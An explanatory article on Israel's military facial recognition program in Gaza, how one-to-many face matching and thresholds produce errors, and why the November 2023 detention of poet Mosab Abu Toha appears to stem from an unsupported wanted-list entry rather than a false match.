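# Israel's facial recognition program in Gaza and the detention of the poet Mosab Abu Toha

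## What was reported, and how a face is checked against a wanted list

In late 2023 the Israeli military began using facial recognition in the Gaza Strip, scanning the faces of Palestinians and checking them against a list of people it wanted to stop. The program became public on 27 March 2024, when The New York Times published Sheera Frenkel's *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*. Frenkel reported that military intelligence was collecting and cataloging faces without people's knowledge or consent, and that the program had picked out hundreds of Palestinians. Her main example was the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers called out of a crowd at a checkpoint on 19 November 2023.

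The program grew out of the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas, the militant group that governed Gaza, raided Israel and took hostages. Intelligence officials told Frenkel they first used the technology to look for those hostages. Once the ground offensive began, Israeli forces increasingly used it to find people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups.

### Who said what

Frenkel does not name the intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers who described the program from the inside. Three of them said they were speaking out because they thought the program misused time and resources, a complaint more about efficiency than about privacy or law. That complaint may have given them a reason to emphasize the program's failures, but hardly a reason to invent the program. An army spokesman declined to discuss activity in Gaza.

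The claims in the Times report do not all have the same backing:

| Sources | What they told Frenkel |
|---|---|
| Four intelligence officers | Military intelligence runs the program, with the signals and cyber intelligence unit known as Unit 8200 taking part. It uses software from Corsight, a company based in Tel Aviv, and also Google Photos, Google's free photo storage service. |
| Three intelligence officers | Cameras scanned Abu Toha's face and software found him on the wanted list. The military brought in Corsight after 7 October. Officers added Google Photos to supplement Corsight's software. |
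| One officer | The technology at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces. The guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad. Unit 8200 had orders to draw up a "hit list" of Hamas members who took part in the attack. |
| Several, number not given | The program catalogs faces without consent. Someone in Abu Toha's home town named him as a Hamas operative, and his file held no specific intelligence to explain the link. |

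The existence of the program and the tools it used are best supported, while the general statement that it flagged the wrong people comes from one officer. Frenkel attributes several points to "one officer" and does not say whether this was the same person each time. The figure of "hundreds" has no attribution of its own, and she gives no count to support it.

Some evidence from outside the Times report supports it. On 23 November 2023, four days after soldiers stopped Abu Toha and four months before the report, the UN's humanitarian office wrote that displaced Palestinians had to show their IDs and "undergo what appears to be a facial recognition scan". Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, quotes the passage in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon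 for facial recognition*, the Guardian reported from documents leaked in November 2026 that the military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition.

### The West Bank and East Jerusalem

Before using facial recognition in Gaza, Israel used it on Palestinians in the West Bank. The Washington Post (2021) described a smartphone app called Blue Wolf, which soldiers there used to photograph Palestinians and match them to stored profiles. The newspaper based its account on interviews with two former soldiers and on testimony that they and four others gave to Breaking the Silence, an organization of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation.

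One of the former soldiers patrolled Hebron in 2020 with an old army-issued phone and orders to take as many pictures as possible. He said children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. Another said the army expected at least 1,500 photographs a week from the unit, and units competed for prizes such as a night off. When the app found a match, it flashed yellow if the soldier was to detain the person, red if he was to arrest them immediately, and green if he was to let them pass.

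Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) reported that the Blue Wolf app drew on Wolf Pack, a database meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family members, permits, license plates and whether the authorities wanted the person. Before Blue Wolf, a soldier who stopped someone had to phone an operations room and ask an operator to look the person up, while the person waited, often for a very long time. The app let soldiers look up the same information themselves.

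Amnesty found a newer system, Red Wolf, at checkpoints in Hebron. An Israeli commander who served there said about ten cameras inside the checkpoint photographed everyone who came through, and the screen could light up green for a face it recognized before the person had shown any ID. If the software did not recognize a face, the soldier could manually attach an ID number to it, and after enough passages the software recognized the person automatically. People entered the database this way just by walking to work or to the shops. The battalion held a competition here too, to see who could add the most new names.

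The police, rather than the army, run a camera network called Mabat 2000 in East Jerusalem's Old City. It dates from around 2000, and in 2017 the authorities planned an upgrade to support facial recognition and alerts for people on a watch list.

Amnesty's evidence is good on what residents and soldiers saw but weaker on how the systems work internally. Its researchers interviewed 21 people in Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and drew on soldiers' testimony from Breaking the Silence. Two other members of the military corroborated the commander's account of Red Wolf, but Amnesty inferred the link between Red Wolf and the Wolf Pack database from the similar information that both display. Amnesty chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research. It wrote to the state in April 2023 and had received no answer by publication.

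In a later interview, Marketplace's *Facial recognition part of Israel's arsenal in Gaza war* (2024), Frenkel contrasted these places with Gaza. She said that the West Bank checkpoints have fixed cameras and that Palestinians know the cameras will scan them. They seem to have learned this from experience, since a former soldier and four residents told The Washington Post that nobody had notified the people of Hebron. People in Gaza had not been notified either, and they lacked that experience.

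### Gaza before October 2023

Israel withdrew its settlers and troops from Gaza in 2005, and according to the Times report it had no facial recognition there before the war. Israeli intelligence officers said they watched Hamas by tapping phone lines, interrogating Palestinian prisoners, collecting drone footage, getting into private social media accounts and hacking telecommunications systems. After 7 October, Unit 8200 went back to this material for information on the attackers.

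The Times report's statement about facial recognition is probably right if it covers only picking a stranger out of a crowd. At Erez, the crossing between northern Gaza and Israel, the Israeli authorities installed a system called Basel for Palestinian workers. It dated from 2004 and had hand and face recognition, according to the Israeli organization Who Profits, whose findings appear in Maki's *HP Will Continue Maintaining Biometric System in the OPT* (2014). But *OTI smart ID cards to power Israel*, a Globes article on the supplier, describes cards that already carried the holder's hand and face data. Such a system compares a worker with the worker's own card, which is very different from identifying a stranger.

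### One person against one card, or one face against many

Facial recognition has two different uses. The simpler one is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. At the Qalandiya crossing in the West Bank, according to Israel Hayom (2019), a worker scans an ID card and faces a camera, and software confirms that the face belongs to the permit holder. The software makes one comparison, and the worker knows it is happening.

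In a one-to-many search nobody makes a claim. The software starts with an unknown face and compares it with every face in a stored collection to find out who the person is. The person need not show a document, or stop, or know that there is a camera. Commercial products differ in their details, but the steps are broadly these:

1. **Finding the face.** The software looks through the image for areas that resemble a face, cuts each one out, and turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.

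2. **Turning it into numbers.** A neural network, a program that has adjusted itself on a very large set of labeled photographs, converts the cut-out into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the color of the eyes. Training has simply pushed the network to give similar lists for two photographs of the same person, and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

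3. **Comparing.** The stored faces have already gone through the same conversion. The software now scores how alike the new list is to each stored one. A common measure is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists together number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths (the length being the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

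4. **Applying the threshold.** Somebody has set a score above which the software will report two images as the same person. Anything below it counts as no match.

5. **Reporting.** If a stored face clears the threshold, the software gives the operator the name attached to it. What happens next is up to people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition software, confirms in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* that most search algorithms compare a face with each stored face separately, sort the scores and return those above the threshold. A significant minority work differently.

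In an invented example, a woman walks past a camera, and the software compares her with three stored faces and gets scores of 0.31, 0.44 and 0.72. If the threshold for a match is 0.6, it reports her as the third person. If the threshold is 0.8, it reports nobody. Innovatrics, a developer, explains in its manual *Accuracy* that a higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. A search can also return several people. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment that compared each face with 167 stored ones and counted every stored image within the set distance as a match.

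Somebody always has the highest score in a search, even when the woman at the camera is not in the collection. Bhatta and Dhakal (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, call this a central problem of one-to-many identification, since the search starts without any information about whether the person is in the collection. At a checkpoint on a road full of families leaving a war zone, most people are presumably not on a wanted list, so the correct result is nearly always no match, and only the threshold keeps the software from returning a name instead.

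A larger collection is also more likely to contain a strong lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews studies which found that as a collection grows, the best-matching strangers score higher, while true matches score about the same. NIST notes that some algorithms correct for this, but Frenkel does not say whether Corsight's does.

It is also unclear how large a collection the software searched in Gaza. It might have compared each passer-by only with the faces of wanted people, or it might have first identified passers-by from a broader collection and then looked up their names on the wanted list. Frenkel's account of Abu Toha reads more like the second, because she writes that the scan identified him and that a program then found him on the list. In the Marketplace interview, she described a single check of everyone on the road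 against a list, which sounds more like the first. A broader collection would have included more potential lookalikes, but it would also have let the military identify people it was not looking for.

### Why light, angle and covered faces matter

The list of numbers describes a picture of a person, so anything that changes the picture changes the numbers. A passport photograph has even light and a face turned squarely to the lens. A camera beside a road photographs people who are walking, looking down, squinting into the sun or half hidden behind someone else. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarizes NIST tests in which no algorithm got above 99% accuracy when matching unposed photographs of this sort to pictures from a kiosk.

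Poor images cause both missed matches and false ones. A shadow across the face can push a wanted man's score below the threshold, but it can also make two strangers look more alike by hiding the details that distinguish them. A scarf over the mouth or a very blurred frame has much the same effect. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how well people recognize faces in low-resolution images, reports that bad lighting can raise both kinds of error and that heavy blur or very low resolution can make a search return the wrong person more often. Andersin makes the same point about Gaza, where poor lighting, movement and awkward angles were common.

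### Two ways to stop the wrong person

All of this concerns whether the software gets the name right. A checkpoint can also stop the wrong person when the name is right, and the two errors need separate terms:

- A **false match** occurs when the software takes one person for another.
- An **unsupported list entry** occurs when the software names the right person, but there was no good ground for having that person on the wanted list.

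Public accounts often don't distinguish between the two errors. The officer who told Frenkel about "false positives" meant people whom the system mistakenly identified as connected to Hamas, which could describe either error. *Incident 659* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists Abu Toha's detention among the program's alleged misidentifications. But Frenkel told Marketplace that the mistake in his case was in the intelligence, which would make it an unsupported list entry.

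The way to prevent such an error depends on whether the software matched the wrong person or the list included someone without good reason. Sharper cameras, a higher match threshold or a soldier who compares the two photographs would reduce false matches. None of these would help someone who was wrongly listed, and better software would make the checkpoint more likely to identify him.

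## How the program in Gaza worked

The military first used the software to look for hostages. An officer told Frenkel that it also tried to identify the bodies of Israelis who died in the attack. An error in that work could mislead a rescue team or a family. Once soldiers began using the software to pick out people for detention, an error could lead them to detain the wrong person.

The search then widened from the attackers on Unit 8200's "hit list" to anyone with ties to an armed group, a much vaguer category. The officers said the goal was to find hostages and to find Hamas fighters whom the military could detain for questioning.

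Frenkel does not report any case in which the program found a hostage or an attacker. This is weak evidence that it found none, because several of her sources were critics of the program and the army spokesman would not discuss it.

One possible success of the program is the arrest of a student in 2026 at Kerem Shalom, the main crossing from Gaza into Israel. According to 9colonne, an Italian news agency, soldiers arrested him as he was about to leave for Rome on an Italian government program. A military spokesperson accused him of belonging to Hamas's northern brigade and taking part in the attack, but a local journalist described a young man who had published three research papers, had spent months seeking permission to leave, and had lost his family in an Israeli airstrike. 9colonne suggests that facial recognition may have identified him, but this is conjecture, and its article cites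 no military statement on how he was recognized.

### How people got onto the list

Officers had two kinds of material for the wanted list, one of which was images of the attack. Unit 8200 went through security camera footage and videos that Hamas had posted on social media. 9colonne reports that Hamas posted thousands of these videos, and that the Israeli authorities used them to build a database of participants' faces, which a special unit now maintains.

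If a video shows a man carrying a rifle through a kibbutz, there is good reason to look for him, but the image may be poor. He may be running, wearing a headband, or visible for only a second. The software then has to compare a poor image from the attack with a poor image from a road in Gaza, which is harder than comparing a passer-by with a passport photograph.

Interrogators also asked Palestinian prisoners to name people from their communities who they believed were part of Hamas. Israel then searched for those people, hoping they would provide more intelligence. Such accusations can be wrong, because a prisoner may be repeating a rumor, settling a score or trying to end the questioning.

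Facial recognition also requires a photograph to go with each name. The Times report does not explain where these photographs came from. One likely source is a database called Rolling Stone. *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), an account by the Israeli news site ynet of the documents leaked that November, describes it as a central military database on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

The broad guidelines one officer described make some sense if the purpose was to gather intelligence, since a person who merely knows Hamas members can be worth questioning. But they mean that a person could be on the list without anyone suspecting them of violence. The list could also grow as soldiers asked each person they detained for more names. Frenkel does not say how long the list was or describe any procedure for taking people off it.

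### Corsight's claims and the officers' experience

Corsight says on its website that its software works even when less than 50 percent of a face is visible. In March 2024, the month of the Times report, its president, Robert Watts, wrote on LinkedIn that the technology could cope with "extreme angles, (even from drones,) darkness, poor quality".

An officer told Frenkel that the software struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces, and that it could not always identify the dead when their faces were injured. The officer's account and Corsight's could both be true, since software that recognizes half a face in a sharp picture may still fail on half a face in a blurred one. Corsight's claims do not include an error rate.

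The officer's complaints fit what was already known about facial recognition. In the NIST report *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) found that the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people when the pictures were good portraits. They attributed the remaining errors largely to aging, facial injury and poor images. With pictures from a kiosk not designed for facial recognition, error rates often exceeded 20% even for the more accurate algorithms, which did badly when the picture cut off part of a face or the person looked sharply down.

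### Google Photos as a second search tool

To make up for Corsight's weaknesses, officers uploaded a database of known persons to Google Photos and used the service's photo search to identify people. Frenkel gives no further detail, but the way Google Photos normally works suggests how they did this. The service groups pictures that seem to show the same face. If an officer adds a picture of an unknown man and the service groups it with pictures of someone in the database, the officer can identify him by the name the military supplied for that person.

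One officer said Google's service was better than other technology at matching faces when only a small part of the face was visible. No figures support this comparison, and it is unclear whether the officers ever tested the two products on the same pictures. The claim is plausible, but Google made its product for people sorting their own photographs, where a false match only puts a picture in the wrong album.

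The military kept Corsight because it could customize the software, but the officers did not explain what they changed. Customizing may have involved the kind of setup British police do when they use Corsight. They connect it to live cameras, load their own list and choose the match threshold. The officers may then have used Corsight to watch a road and Google Photos to work on difficult pictures afterwards, though Frenkel does not confirm this.

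### Independent tests of Corsight

Corsight has long cited American tests of its technology. Biometric Update's *Corsight AI receives top ranking in 2020 Biometric Technology Rally* gives its score as 99.65% for faces without masks, in a ten-day trial that the US Department of Homeland Security ran with 582 volunteers. The company also said it had come top in a NIST test for reducing bias, in a press release reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *Corsight AI facial recognition tech ranks top in NIST bias testing* (2022). That test compared one face with another, which is easier than searching a list. Computer Weekly later looked for public NIST data to support a related claim, that Corsight had the lowest bias of any algorithm NIST had tested, and found none.

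The best evidence comes from Britain, where Essex Police, a county force east of London, has used Corsight since August 2024. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from 2022 in which 401 actors and police cadets walked through crowds in London and Cardiff, passing the cameras nearly 4,000 times in total. To measure how many listed people the software found, the laboratory added the participants' photographs to a list of about 180,000 police custody images. It then removed their photographs and ran the video again, so that any alert for a participant was a false match.

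The results depend heavily on the threshold, which uses a different scale from the cosine scores described earlier. The table converts the laboratory's rates into false alerts per 100,000 people who pass the camera and are not on the list. The laboratory measured the rates for the longer list and divided them by ten to estimate the rates for the shorter one.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts per 100,000, list of 18,000 images | False alerts per 100,000, list of 180,000 images |
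|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | about 120 | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 92% | about 52 | about 520 |
| 55 | 89% | about 17 | about 170 |
| 60 | 87% | about 5 | about 50 |

Even at these low rates, many alerts can be false when a large crowd contains few wanted people. Suppose 100,000 people walk down a road, 100 of them are on a list of 18,000 images, and the threshold is 55. The software finds 89 of the 100 and also flags about 17 people who are not on the list, so roughly one alert in six is false. At a threshold of 45, it finds only five more wanted people but flags about 120 others, and more than half of the alerts are false. The numbers in this example are invented, since the military has published neither its threshold nor the size of its list. But an army that badly wants to avoid missing anyone has a reason to set the threshold low.

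A second British test produced a much lower success rate. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold of 55, the software found 50.7% of the people on the list, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports. False matches were again very rare, with six people misidentified in the whole study. Street conditions probably explain some of the gap between 50.7% and 89%, because both studies found that conditions affected the results. Even within the National Physical Laboratory's video, the share of listed people found ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

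Essex Police's own record also shows few false matches. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) counts about 2.6 million faces over 76 deployments, with 350 positive alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. The force cannot know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. It paused deployments after the Cambridge study and resumed them in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the next 353,000 faces produced no false match.

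Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains the force's choice of threshold by citing the police's chief scientific adviser, who thought that a threshold above 55 risked missing dangerous offenders, while lowering it to 51 would find slightly more people but cause more false alarms. Essex also restricts its list to certain groups, such as people wanted by the courts, suspects and missing people at increased risk, and records the reasons for the list before each deployment. No such rules have been made public for the program in Gaza.

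The British error rates are not a reliable guide to the software's accuracy in Gaza. The National Physical Laboratory used video filmed on bright, sunny days, and the participants' reference photographs were well-lit portraits taken the same day. Nobody tested Watts's claims about drones or darkness. The software version tested, Apollo 4, may also be newer than the version the military used in 2023.

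The laboratory's results also give little indication of how well the software distinguishes one Palestinian from another, because the laboratory compared Asian, Black and white participants and had no separate category for Arabs. With the longer list and a low threshold of 40, the software gave false alerts on about 10% of passes by Black women and 0.2% of passes by white women. Differences of this size make it hard to guess the rate for a group that was not measured separately.

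Still, the tests help interpret the officer's statement that the program wrongly flagged civilians. With good pictures and a strict threshold, Corsight's software seldom mistakes one person for another. If many civilians were wrongly flagged in Gaza, then the pictures were much worse, the threshold was lower, the list was very long, or the software often correctly matched people to a list that wrongly included them. The last explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, since every British test was run on the assumption that the people on the list belonged there.

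### Cameras on the evacuation roads

The Israeli military gave soldiers entering Gaza cameras equipped with facial recognition. It also set up checkpoints with face-scanning cameras along the major roads that Palestinians were using to escape the fighting. The checkpoints were an efficient way to search because a large part of the population had to pass a few points on foot. The people scanned were mostly families trying to reach safety, and they had little practical choice about it.

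Forensic Architecture, a London research group that investigates state violence, identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled biometric cameras, according to Andersin's article for the Lieber Institute. The operator of a remotely controlled camera could be somewhere other than the checkpoint. If so, the soldier who called someone out of the crowd may never have seen the two pictures the software had matched. Andersin does not explain how the group established that the cameras were biometric, which is difficult to tell from a camera's appearance alone.

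The UN humanitarian office noted in November 2023 that people had to show their IDs as well as undergo the apparent scan. By recording people's faces as they held up their IDs, the military could attach names to the faces and keep both, much as soldiers in Hebron did with Red Wolf. The checkpoints could thus add to the collection as well as search it. Reporting from November 2026 supports this, at least for the photographs. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the Guardian's investigation found that the military routinely photographed Palestinians at checkpoints after 7 October, including people displaced by airstrikes.

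### The upload to Amazon's cloud

The same investigation identified a third company, Amazon, in addition to the two in the Times report. According to the Jerusalem Post, the department responsible for Rolling Stone notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. The department wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, in a facial recognition project. The 3.5 million photographs went to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv as part of a larger transfer of military data, including sensitive intelligence. The military reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages and people it suspected of terrorism, which is similar to what Frenkel's sources had described.

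The investigation is based on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. ynet points out that the article did not show the documents. The investigation's two writers, Yuval Abraham and Harry Davies, also made *NAZA*, a Guardian-backed film that the article promotes. This is a reason to want the documents published, but the account is specific about the department, the service and the number of photographs, and it fits what Frenkel reported more than two years earlier.

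It is less clear how the upload relates to the checkpoint program. Ynet reports that the writers said they did not know whether the millions of photographs came from the checkpoints, although the summary above its article says that some did. The Jerusalem Post describes the use of Rekognition partly as an experiment and does not report that it ran on live checkpoint cameras. Given the dates, the upload is unlikely to have played any part in the November 2023 stops.

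The military's collection of 3.5 million images gave it far more faces than any plausible list of wanted people. The collection was nearly twenty times as large as the list in the British laboratory test, though one person may appear in many images. If the software searched all of it, most false matches would name someone the military was not looking for, so the passer-by could walk on. A wanted man might also be misidentified this way and walk on, while a few people would be wrongly matched to someone on the wanted list.

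## The detention of Mosab Abu Toha and what went wrong

Mosab Abu Toha is a poet and essayist from Beit Lahia in northern Gaza. He taught English in UN schools and founded Gaza's first English-language library. He won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for Commentary for his New Yorker essays on the war, which combine "deep reporting with the intimacy of memoir", according to the citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Mosab Abu Toha, contributor, The New Yorker* (2025).

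### The detention as he tells it

Abu Toha's fullest account of his detention is his New Yorker essay, *A Palestinian Poet's Perilous Journey Out of Gaza*. Soon after reaching Egypt, he also described the detention in a December 2023 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *A Harrowing Detention in Gaza*.

Abu Toha's youngest child, Mostafa, then three, is an American citizen, and on 4 November the family's names appeared on the list of people approved to cross into Egypt at Rafah. They set out the next day but turned back when a friend told them of gunfire at an Israeli checkpoint. On 19 November they tried again, by donkey cart, along Salah al-Din Road, the highway that was supposed to give civilians safe passage south. After about 13 kilometers they came to a checkpoint where soldiers controlled the crowd with a tank and a sand barrier.

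A soldier with a megaphone was calling people out of the line by what they wore or carried. Abu Toha held up the family's travel documents, but the soldier was telling people, "don't show me your ID. Just look my way," he recalled on the radio. Then the soldier called for the young man with the black backpack and the red-haired boy. Abu Toha put Mostafa down and joined a line of men on their knees. About half an hour later he heard soldiers call his full name, Mosab Mostafa Hasan Abu Toha, although he had not shown anyone his identity card.

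Soldiers made Abu Toha undress completely at gunpoint and turn around. They let him put most of his clothes back on, tied his hands, blindfolded him and fastened a numbered bracelet to his wrist. A man speaking English told him that arrested Hamas members had named him as a member. Abu Toha denied it and asked for proof. The man slapped him and said, "You get me proof that you are not Hamas!" Later, soldiers kicked him in the stomach and the face. They drove him to a detention center at Be'er Sheva in southern Israel, where he was one of more than a hundred detainees.

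The next day a soldier at a computer photographed him, and a doctor asked about chronic illnesses but seemed uninterested in his pain. Late that evening an officer he calls Captain T. brought him coffee and questioned him. Abu Toha talked about his years in the United States, his teaching and his whereabouts on the morning of 7 October. The captain asked whether he knew of any Hamas tunnels or planned ambushes, then asked for his relatives' names and ages. These questions did little to test whether the accusation was true, but they fit what an officer told Frenkel, that the purpose of such stops was to gather more intelligence.

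Captain T. said it might take several days to check Abu Toha's answers. But that same night a soldier told him in English, "We are sorry about the mistake. You are going home." He heard someone else ask whether this was the writer. On Tuesday, 21 November, soldiers drove him back to the checkpoint, and he found his wife and children in Deir al-Balah, a city further south. The soldiers never found the family's passports.

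### The military's statement and the campaign for his release

The military explained the detention in a short statement that Tuesday. The Daily Beast's *New Yorker Writer Detained in Gaza Has Been Released* quotes the statement as citing intelligence on "a number of interactions between several civilians and terror organizations". The military questioned these civilians, including Abu Toha, and then released him. The statement did not mention cameras or facial recognition.

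The interrogator who slapped Abu Toha had called him a member of Hamas, but the statement described him as a civilian and referred to "interactions", a word that could include a conversation with a neighbor. The statement did not mention a mistake. According to The Intercept (2024), the military never charged him with a crime.

By then many people outside Gaza were asking about him. His wife, Maram, had kept his phone and used it to alert his friends. On Monday David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, told his staff about the arrest, and the writers' organizations PEN International and PEN America made public appeals. His American publisher, City Lights, also made an appeal, in a post that Publishers Weekly reproduced. City Lights offered his poetry collection as a free download, The Forward reported. On Tuesday, before the release, Israeli officials told Remnick that Abu Toha would be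 back in Gaza by the end of the day.

Abu Toha credits the campaign with his release. The timing supports him, because the soldier apologized on Monday night, hours after the appeals began and far sooner than the captain had predicted. Another possibility is that the captain believed him. If the campaign did lead to his release, the error came to light because he had friends at a famous magazine. Abu Toha makes a similar point in his essay, where he thinks of the many others taken from the checkpoint whose friends could not help them.

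### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on how long Abu Toha was detained, mostly because they count the time differently. *Mosab Abu Toha*, a profile from the Committee to Protect Journalists, gives 54 hours. Remnick said more than 48 hours, and the Times report says two days. PEN America's *Mosab Abu Toha* says he was released "three days later", which is right only if Sunday and Tuesday both count as full days.

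It is less clear how many other people were taken. Abu Toha estimated on the radio that there were about 80 people in the line he joined, while the Times report describes him sitting in a tent with several dozen men. TIME's *Gaza-Based Poet Mosab Abu Toha Was Afraid of Becoming a News Statistic* quotes the lawyer Diana Buttu, who spoke to the family, as saying that his wife put the number at around 200. None of these figures comes from a record, and they may all be honest estimates from different places and times, since he was on his knees for much of it and she was on the road.

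The order of events also differs slightly. In the essay, soldiers call his name first and handcuff him after the strip search. In one passage of the Times report, they handcuff him and take him to the tent before calling his name. The essay is probably the better guide because Abu Toha wrote it himself within weeks, but it does not mention the tent.

The evidence for the beating is his own testimony, which is much the same in his essay and his radio interviews. He had an X-ray at a hospital in Gaza the day after his release, but the doctor's computer was not working and he never got a result. When The New Yorker asked about his story, an army spokesperson replied only that the army treats detainees in line with international standards. His testimony also appears in a February 2026 CPJ report that collects accounts of abuse in Israeli custody from 58 journalists. When CPJ asked the army about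 specific allegations in the report, the army asked for ID numbers and coordinates instead of answering.

### The error was in the list

In December 2023 Remnick said it was unclear whether someone had made a false accusation or a surveillance system had given the Israelis bad information. Three months later, officials told Frenkel that the facial recognition software had identified Abu Toha and found him on the wanted list. They said he was on the list because someone in Beit Lahia had named him as a Hamas operative, and his file held no specific intelligence to explain the connection.

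If that is right, the software identified Abu Toha correctly, and the mistake was listing him without supporting evidence. The best evidence that it matched him to the right name is his own account that soldiers called out his full name. If the software had mistaken him for someone else, they would presumably have called out the other man's name.

His account also supports the second half of the officials' story. In an essay published months before the Times report, he wrote that an interrogator told him Hamas prisoners had named him. An interrogator might invent this to get a confession, but the officers had no such motive when they told Frenkel much the same in 2024. Nobody has explained who the accuser was, whether that person was in custody at the time, or whether there was more than one accuser. The military's "intelligence" about interactions may have been only this accusation.

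Abu Toha suggested another reason in Fresh Air's *'My losses started the day I was born'* (2024). He said he could not claim that soldiers took him for being a poet, but he thought his articles for American publications had something to do with it. The officials' account does not rule this out, since a person who resents a well-known neighbor may be more likely to name him. But someone asked "Isn't this the writer?" only after the soldier apologized, which suggests that at least some of his captors had not known who he was.

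Many accounts nevertheless treat the case as a false match. Israel Hayom (2024) wrote that Abu Toha's face was "mistakenly matched" to the list. The Verge, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, gave him as an example of Corsight's tool wrongly identifying people as connected to Hamas. The OECD's incident monitor attaches machine-written explanations to news stories, and several of those in *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* cite a malfunction or a misidentification.

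The army detained Abu Toha by mistake after a person made an accusation against him and an intelligence service recorded it. The facial recognition software then worked as its operators intended. Frenkel's article also mentions false positives and grainy footage, so readers will naturally connect those problems with his detention, the article's most memorable case.

### What the camera did

It is still not known which software matched him. The Verge implies that it was Corsight's, which is a reasonable guess because Google Photos is poorly suited to watching a moving crowd. Frenkel does not say which software it was, and the officials may not have told her.

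It is also unclear whether the camera caused the stop or only supplied his name afterwards. The officials said that he walked into the range of the cameras and that the software found him on the list, but they did not say whether this happened before the soldier called him out.

Facial recognition software may have flagged Abu Toha's face on camera as he approached, and an operator may then have described him to the soldier with the megaphone. This would explain why the soldier could pick him out by his backpack and his son's hair, and why people had to look toward the soldiers. If so, Abu Toha would have walked through the checkpoint had he not been on the list.

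The soldiers may instead have chosen men by eye and scanned them afterwards. Abu Toha thought the selection looked random, and a man kneeling behind him could not understand why they had picked a farmer. The half-hour wait also makes more sense if the soldiers did not yet know who Abu Toha was. He told Frenkel that he heard someone say the army had used a "new technology" on the group, which sounds like a scan of people already in custody. After the soldiers called his name, he was with only about ten others, though these may just have been the next batch for the strip search.

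His own accounts fit the second version somewhat better, though the cameras may have flagged some people while the soldiers chose others. In the second version, facial recognition may have decided what happened after the stop, though it did not cause it. A man with no entry on the list might have answered a few questions and gone on to Rafah. Abu Toha was on the approved list for the crossing, and nobody has explained how he could be both cleared to leave Gaza and wanted for questioning. Different authorities may have kept the two lists without comparing them.

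### An invented example with numbers

Some arithmetic helps to show how the two kinds of error add up at a busy checkpoint. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

Suppose the software compares each passer-by with every name on the wanted list, and each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The chance that a passer-by matches somebody on the list by mistake is then about the length of the list times that error rate. For a list of 1,000 names it is 0.1%, and for 10,000 names it is 1%. (The exact formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the error rate and *N* the length of the list, but for small numbers the result is nearly the same.)

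If 100,000 people pass, 500 of them on the list, and the software detects 90% of those 500, it makes 450 correct matches. It also makes false matches among the other 99,500 people, about 100 with the short list and about 995 with the long one. If a fifth of the entries on the list are unsupported, like Abu Toha's, then 90 of the 450 correct matches also lead soldiers to stop someone without good reason.

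| | 1,000 names | 10,000 names | Perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 450 | 450 | 500 |
| Of these, unsupported entries | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| False matches | about 100 | about 995 | 0 |
| All wrongful stops | about 190 | about 1,085 | 100 |
| Wrongful share of all stops | about 35% | about 75% | 20% |

With the long list, three in four stops are wrongful, even though the software makes a false match only once in a million comparisons. Perfect software would eliminate the false matches, but it would stop all 100 people who should not have been on the list, instead of 90 of them.

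With good pictures, the error rate is probably lower than one in a million. In the British laboratory test of Corsight's software, the rate at a threshold of 55 works out to roughly one in a hundred million. At that rate, even the long list would produce only about 10 false matches, compared with 90 wrongful stops from unsupported entries. Grainy images or a lower threshold in Gaza would increase the number of false matches by an unknown amount.

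The example keeps the number of listed people who pass at 500, however long the list is. In practice, a longer list would probably catch more people, and if the army lengthened it by adding names based on weak accusations, the share of unsupported entries would also rise.

### Whether a soldier would catch the error

Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Frenkel that having a person check each match before anyone acts on it was unlikely to help much. He said soldiers would probably not question the technology when it identified someone as a militant, even though it makes mistakes. The tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it is known as automation bias.

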